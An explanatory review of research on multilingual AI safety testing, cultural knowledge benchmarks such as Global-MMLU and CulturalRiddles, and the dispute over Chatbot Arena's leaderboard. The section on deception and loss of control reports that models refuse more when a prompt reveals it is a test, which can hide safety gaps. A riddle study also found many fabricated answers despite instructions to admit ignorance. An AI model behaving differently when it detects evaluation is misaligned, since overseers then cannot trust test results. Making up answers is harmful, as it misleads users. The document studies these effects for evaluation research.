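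The survey recommends that researchers document the languages they study, and calls for work on multilingual evaluation, generating training data and how safety training carries over between languages. Three of its five authors were at the lab, which had an interest in showing that its speciality was neglected, but the finding rests on a count of published papers, which anyone can check. A bigger limitation is that the survey leaves out machine learning conferences and companies' own reports, where much safety research appears. The lab made similar arguments to governments that week in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, by Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025).

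### AFRIGUARD: refusal or incomprehension?

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) have since done some of the missing work in *AfriGuard*, building a safety dataset in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Most of the researchers belong to Masakhane, a network for research on African languages. One is from Cohere Labs, which also gave the project access to its models through a Catalyst Grant.

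xAI's Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular African countries. The researchers chose it partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects. For each scenario, Grok wrote two harmful requests and two harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything that mentions, say, ethnic tension. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected Google's translations of them. This produced about 2,000 requests per language. Unlike the Aya red-teaming prompts, these requests were first written in English by a model, so they may miss harms that only a local writer would think of.

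The researchers first tested whether models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Many developers do this with a guard model, a separate model that screens what users write. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1 or less on F1, a 100-point measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general model adapted to African languages, scored 90.6. Every model scored below 60 when it had to identify the type of harm.

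They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate models' answers out of 100 for how safely they handled the request and how good the language was.

| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Language quality: African languages | Language quality: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
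| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |

The lab's own Tiny Aya did better than Qwen3.5 4B, a model of similar size, but its safety score was still about 30 points lower in African languages than in English. (The judge and the top model both come from OpenAI, which may have helped GPT-5.6 Luna.)

Azime and colleagues found that a model often failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was garbled, incomplete or beside the point, which they call "incidental non-assistance". A test that counts unhelpful answers as refusals would rate that model as safe, although the model might become more dangerous as its Yoruba improved. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and recommends reporting any measure of harm together with how well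 the model understood the prompts.

Training on the new data raised the score of Earth, one of Tiny Aya's regional versions, from 75.5 to 86.8 for recognising harmful requests in African languages. It also turned more of Earth's unhelpful answers into proper refusals.

### Do current models still show the gap?

At least one recent commercial model refuses harmful requests at nearly the same rate across widely spoken languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which has no evident link to Cohere, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language settings. The study compared English with Spanish and Chinese, so it provides little evidence about languages with less data. The AFRIGUARD results suggest that the safety gap for those languages can also be small, at about two points for GPT-5.6 Luna, but is much larger in the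 open-weight models that developers in Africa could run independently.

The safety gap between languages doesn't always favour English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared refusals of harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% in English and 63.8% in Kannada, whereas Google's Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9% in English and 93.0% in Kannada. Gemma may be safer in Kannada, or it may refuse more prompts in that language whether or not they are harmful.

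Small differences in results are hard to trust when a model does the judging. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a joint exercise by government safety institutes in which human experts disagreed with automated results in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

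### Deception and loss of control

The lab's safety work covers models that produce harmful content or help people do harm. It doesn't test whether a model would deceive its developers, pursue goals of its own or resist correction. A model could refuse every Aya red-teaming prompt in all eight languages and still do any of these things. The 2025 survey has no category for deception or loss of control, partly because of the conferences it covered.

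The two kinds of research overlap on the question of whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In the experiment with Indian languages, refusal rates rose for every combination of model and language when the prompt made clear that it was a test. For Qwen3-32B, the gap in refusal rates between English and Kannada shrank from 17 percentage points to less than 3. A safety test could therefore miss most of a language gap if the model detects the test, though this result isn't evidence that the model was deceiving anyone.

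### Global-MMLU: whose knowledge counts?

Translated knowledge tests have a similar cultural problem. MMLU is a widely used English test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history and US law. Developers often translate it to measure how much a model knows in other languages. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined the cultural assumptions in these questions in *Global MMLU*.

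They drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had 200 paid and volunteer annotators mark those that required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. At least three people reviewed each question. The annotators marked 28% of the questions as culturally sensitive. Western cultures accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and North America and Europe for 84.9% of the region labels. The paper at one point describes all of the 28% as requiring Western knowledge, but these proportions suggest a figure closer to 24%. The annotators marked 68% of humanities questions as culturally sensitive, but hardly any in science and mathematics.

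The researchers then translated MMLU into 41 languages with Google Translate. Paid professionals corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers corrected parts of 11 others. For ten more languages, the lab used professional translations published by OpenAI, and it left the remaining 16 as machine translations. A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to qualify for the volunteer group, so much of the text in those 11 languages may also be uncorrected.

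Ranking 14 models separately on culturally sensitive and culturally neutral questions changed their order. Compared with the ranking on the full sample of 2,850 questions, an average of 3.4 ranks per language changed on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. The difference between these figures overstates the effect of culture, because the neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample and their ranking was bound to be closer to the full one. The sensitive questions also come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where some models may be stronger. A fairer comparison would use two sets of the same size with the same mix of subjects.

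Cohere's own models tended to do better on the culturally sensitive questions, which is a reason for caution about the lab's advice to report them separately. The result is also limited evidence of cultural knowledge, because those questions mostly reward knowledge of the United States. Global-MMLU is useful for showing MMLU's American bias, but not for testing whether a model knows much about countries such as Nigeria or Nepal.

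### CulturalRiddles and Quebec French

To test that, people from each place have to write the questions. In October 2026, the lab's Open Science Community and outside researchers released a set of 6,191 riddles by 167 volunteers from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a German riddle that asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The solver has to read the date in the German order, as 9 November, think of what happened on that date, and recall that Germans call it *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate.

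Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79.4% of the riddles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76.3%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, 63.8%. No model with 8 billion parameters or fewer exceeded 10.4%, and Tiny Aya's regional versions had no significant advantage in their own regions. No model solved more than 22% of the riddles in Lumasaba, from Uganda, or Mongondow, from Indonesia. Although the prompt instructed models to say "I don't know" when they couldn't solve a riddle, only 0.8% of the answers scored by people or simple rules did so, while 24% were made up or irrelevant.

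Language explains only part of the low scores. When the researchers gave five strong models English translations of riddles from five of the hardest communities, accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.4%. The same models solved about 69% of the riddles from communities with high-resource languages, so translation closed only about a fifth of the gap. Some clues may have been lost in translation, but much of what the models lack is probably local knowledge.

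Native speakers' labels covered 59% of the 170,520 answers, and simple rules and two model judges scored most of the rest. The judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. However, they were lenient towards the strongest models, jointly accepting 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. They also rejected at least a quarter of the correct answers that differed from the expected one.

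The comparison between communities is weaker, because most had only one or two writers. Almost half of the writers who answered a survey had tried their riddles on AI tools to judge the difficulty, so a low score may partly be due to the writer working harder to defeat the models. One or two volunteers also can't represent a whole culture, and some riddles depend on knowledge specific to one generation or region.

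Canadian French was among the eight easiest communities, so Cohere's plan with Mila to start with Quebec French is a slightly odd choice if the aim is to help the people models serve worst. The announcement, dated 27 May 2026, presents the research as a way to help businesses and public bodies adopt AI, and Cohere is expanding in Quebec. The choice still has a good scientific case, since a model can write fluent French but know little about how Quebec's institutions work. The announcement describes research directions but no dataset, test or date for results.

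## The Leaderboard Illusion: the case against Chatbot Arena and the reply

Most tests of language models use fixed questions, which developers can train on once the test is public. Chatbot Arena, which opened in May 2023, avoids this by letting the public ask the questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The votes produce a ranking that companies compete to top. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the site's rules favour a few large companies. The site's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, accepted some of the criticism and rejected most of it.

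### How votes become scores

A plain win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each model *i* a positive strength π_i and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

If model A is twice as strong as B, it should win two-thirds of their battles. If B is also twice as strong as C, then A is four times as strong as C and should beat it 80% of the time, even if they have never been compared directly. The operator's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It then converts those strengths to Arena scores on a logarithmic scale. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of battles, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

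The method needs unbiased sampling, so a model's score must come from representative votes, not from the best of several attempts. Conditions must also stay the same. If users start asking more programming questions, old votes become a poor predictor of how a retired model would do today. Battles must also connect all the models, directly or through shared opponents, or the scores of one group can't be compared with those of another.

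Even when these conditions hold, a single score for each model is a simplification. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ.

### The audit and Cohere's interest in it

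The audit covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025 and draws on about 2 million battles. Most of the data came from the operator's public releases, which leave out private tests. To find those, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models can misidentify their makers, so the counts of private tests are estimates.

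Cohere has both its commercial Command models and its Aya models on the leaderboard. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its lab, including Hooker and Fadaee as senior authors. The others were at universities and the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the site. The study began with Cohere's own submissions, because Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. When the lab asked the organisers about this in November 2024, it learned that some companies were testing several model versions in private.

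"The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses all of this. Chatbot Arena's operator isn't neutral either, since it depends on developers to supply models and its changelog now refers to "our customers".

### Private variants

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. Meta had 43 if the separate leaderboard for images is included. They found none from academic labs. A company could see how all its variants scored and publish only the one it liked best. The researchers called this practice an unstated policy for preferred providers.

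In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operator answered that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Large labs submit more because they develop more. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting vision models, which was two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. (The paper counts four from Cohere on the main leaderboard, all for its own experiments.)

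Cohere was not shut out. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test several variants, so the published rules can't have been very clear on this, and a small lab could easily have missed the opportunity.

The version of Llama 4 that reached second place was an experimental one that Meta had customised to please human judges. It differed from the model people could download, so its high score was of little use to them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operator said Meta should have made the difference clearer and promised to update its own policies.

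### How much does picking the best variant help?

Part of the gain from testing many variants is luck. Each score rests on a limited number of votes, so even identical models get slightly different scores, and the highest is probably too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect across leaderboards generally, where the top models tend to look better than they are. The rest comes from real differences between variants, since voters may like one more than another.

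Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and found that the best of 20 variants would score about 50 points higher than a single submission. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points, even after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. If variants' scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is a known number of standard deviations above the average. The table illustrates this for standard deviations of 5 points, which is roughly what luck alone produces with 3,000 votes, and 27 points, which also includes real differences between variants.

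| Variants tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Gain if the spread is 5 points | Gain if the spread is 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 42 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 | 50 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 54 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 61 |

The smaller spread gives LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants, and the larger one gives the paper's figure of 50 points for 20 variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and mixed real differences with luck. LMArena considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's job.

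Luck adds more when there are fewer votes. At 1,000 votes per variant, the 11 points in the table would become about 19.

New votes reduce the part of the advantage that comes from luck. If the site pools 3,000 votes from private testing with 3,000 new ones, about half of that part remains, and eventually it disappears. The part that comes from real differences between variants stays, because Arena's users do prefer the chosen variant. The dispute is largely about whether that remaining advantage counts as bias. If a company releases exactly the model it tested, the score correctly measures how much these users like it. The score is a worse guide to which company builds better models, since a company that picks from 27 variants will tend to beat an equally good company that enters only one. Readers could allow for this if they knew how many variants each company had tested.

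Picking the best of several similar variants also raises a score less than picking the best of as many independent ones. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They mainly studied a leaderboard with fixed questions, where related models make many of the same mistakes. On Chatbot Arena, variants face different prompts and voters, so the chance errors in their scores are probably closer to independent.

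The paper's largest figure, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, is hard to defend. It still appears in a summary box in the revised version, but it would require a spread of about 65 points in the variants' scores, and it contradicts the main text's figure of 50 points for 20 variants.

### Testing it on the live site

The lab also tried private testing itself in March 2025, using its Aya Vision models. It submitted two identical copies of the 8-billion-parameter version without telling the operator they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them.

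LMArena called the 17-point gap between the identical copies ordinary statistical noise, and the numbers support that. The 95% confidence intervals were about 20 points either way and overlapped heavily. Two identical models with intervals that wide would differ by about 12 points on average. The test shows that luck can move a model several places, but not that submitting twice reliably adds 17 points, since the better copy was only 8.5 points above the average of the two.

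The second test used two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, each slightly better than the other on some of the lab's benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their intervals overlap too, but only slightly, and a gap this large would appear by chance roughly 3% of the time if voters liked both equally, so the choice of version probably mattered. The standard deviation of the two scores is 27 points, the same as the spread in the table, but two models are far too few to establish what is typical.

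### Who gets the data?

Developers who run their own models for the site see every prompt users send those models, so they learn more about what users ask when their models appear in more battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

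LMArena objected that the paper undercounted open models, whose share was 40.9% by LMArena's own statistics. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, and proprietary models make up the other 61.4%. The percentages may still count different things, because LMArena has said elsewhere that over 40% of battles "include an open model". If the 40.9% means this, open models fill a smaller share of the places, since each battle has two.

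The totals also make the gap between types of model look wider than it is. If the remaining 119 models are all proprietary, they received an average of 0.52% of the data each, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open-source one. The differences between companies are larger. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles in a day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka.

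The operator says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice gives the most data to companies that are already ahead, and it fits poorly with the consistent sampling rate that Singh and colleagues say the operator promised in December 2024. Private testing adds to the imbalance. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

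### Does training on Arena data raise the score?

To find out how valuable the data is, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with different amounts of it. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. For ArenaHard, they used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

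| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract, while the MMLU score stayed roughly flat. The researchers concluded that Arena data helps models do well on Arena without making them better in general. They also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

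LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model rather than by human votes, and that the result is therefore not reliable evidence about Chatbot Arena scores. The researchers defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between rankings on the two. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of one trained on very similar prompts. The experiment makes it likely that the data helps, but doesn't show how many Arena points it adds.

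The evidence for overfitting is even weaker. Practice at answering users' requests wouldn't normally teach a model much chemistry or law, so a flat MMLU score is unsurprising. Open-ended prompts from a different group of users would have been a better test. If the trained model also improved on those, Arena data would simply be good training data, though unequal access to it would still be unfair.

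### Models that disappear

LMArena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, which they call "silent deprecation". This had happened to 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models. The difference is fairly modest, but the lack of notice was a failing. In its reply, LMArena didn't dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

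Removal can also distort the scores of the models that remain. In one simulation, four models competed on two kinds of task, and the mix shifted from the first kind to the second halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking. In another, with seven models, leaving out many of the possible pairings put four models in the wrong order. The researchers designed both simulations to show what can go wrong, so the results don't establish how much the real ranking was distorted. But the mix of prompts on the site has changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

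In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) analyzed a public set of about 57,000 real Arena votes on 64 models. Deleting the most influential model and all its battles moved 28 others in the ranking, by up to ten places. This overstates the effect of ordinary retirement, because Arena still uses a retired model's old battles to calculate the other models' scores.

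### What the operator changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations, and Arena has fully adopted only one. The last column of the table is based on *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy in late 2026.

| Recommendation | LMArena's position in 2025 | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Refused; it publishes only the scores of publicly available models | Gives the results of private tests to the provider alone |
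| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; every provider may test several | Same, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models | Promised only clearer rules | No shares; considers availability, newer versions, price and score |
| Choose battles that most reduce uncertainty | Defended showing the best models more often | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for users' experience |
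| List all retired models | Accepted | Keeps a public list |

LMArena also offered to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It then introduced a broader policy. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 any model that went through anonymous testing has carried a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes, though the policy doesn't specify how many. Readers can tell from the tag that a score may partly reflect luck, but not how many variants the company tried.

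In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. It says this keeps scores unbiased regardless of how it chooses the battles. The change should correct for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't supply the votes a retired model never received on new kinds of prompts.

LMArena has scaled back its commitment to open data. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promised only "a fraction of the data". That version also mentioned extra battles for new and leading models, but the latest text omits this detail. Both changes make it harder for outsiders to repeat the audit.

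The researchers revised the paper in response to LMArena's criticisms. It now includes the confidence intervals that LMArena had complained were missing and describes a simulation that uses the Bradley–Terry model, which LMArena said the original lacked. The researchers still consider publishing every score the most urgent change, and wrote that there is "no reasonable scientific justification" for letting preferred companies choose which results to disclose. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, published the paper in 2025. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the conference site no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI, but it keeps the numbers and the argument.

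### How stable are the rankings?

Even without private testing, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes from an old public Arena dataset swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of the two had lost to a model ranked below 40th. By contrast, changing the leader on MT-bench, a smaller test with carefully written questions and expert judges, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

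Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes to remove, so their result doesn't mean that two random mistakes would upset the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes to the same dataset barely affected the overall order. Across their seven datasets, putting one model above another with no overlap between their confidence intervals also took about 13 times as many targeted changes as swapping their positions. The broad order is therefore much more reliable than the exact places. When two models' intervals overlap, as they often do near the top, the ranking gives little reason to prefer the higher one.
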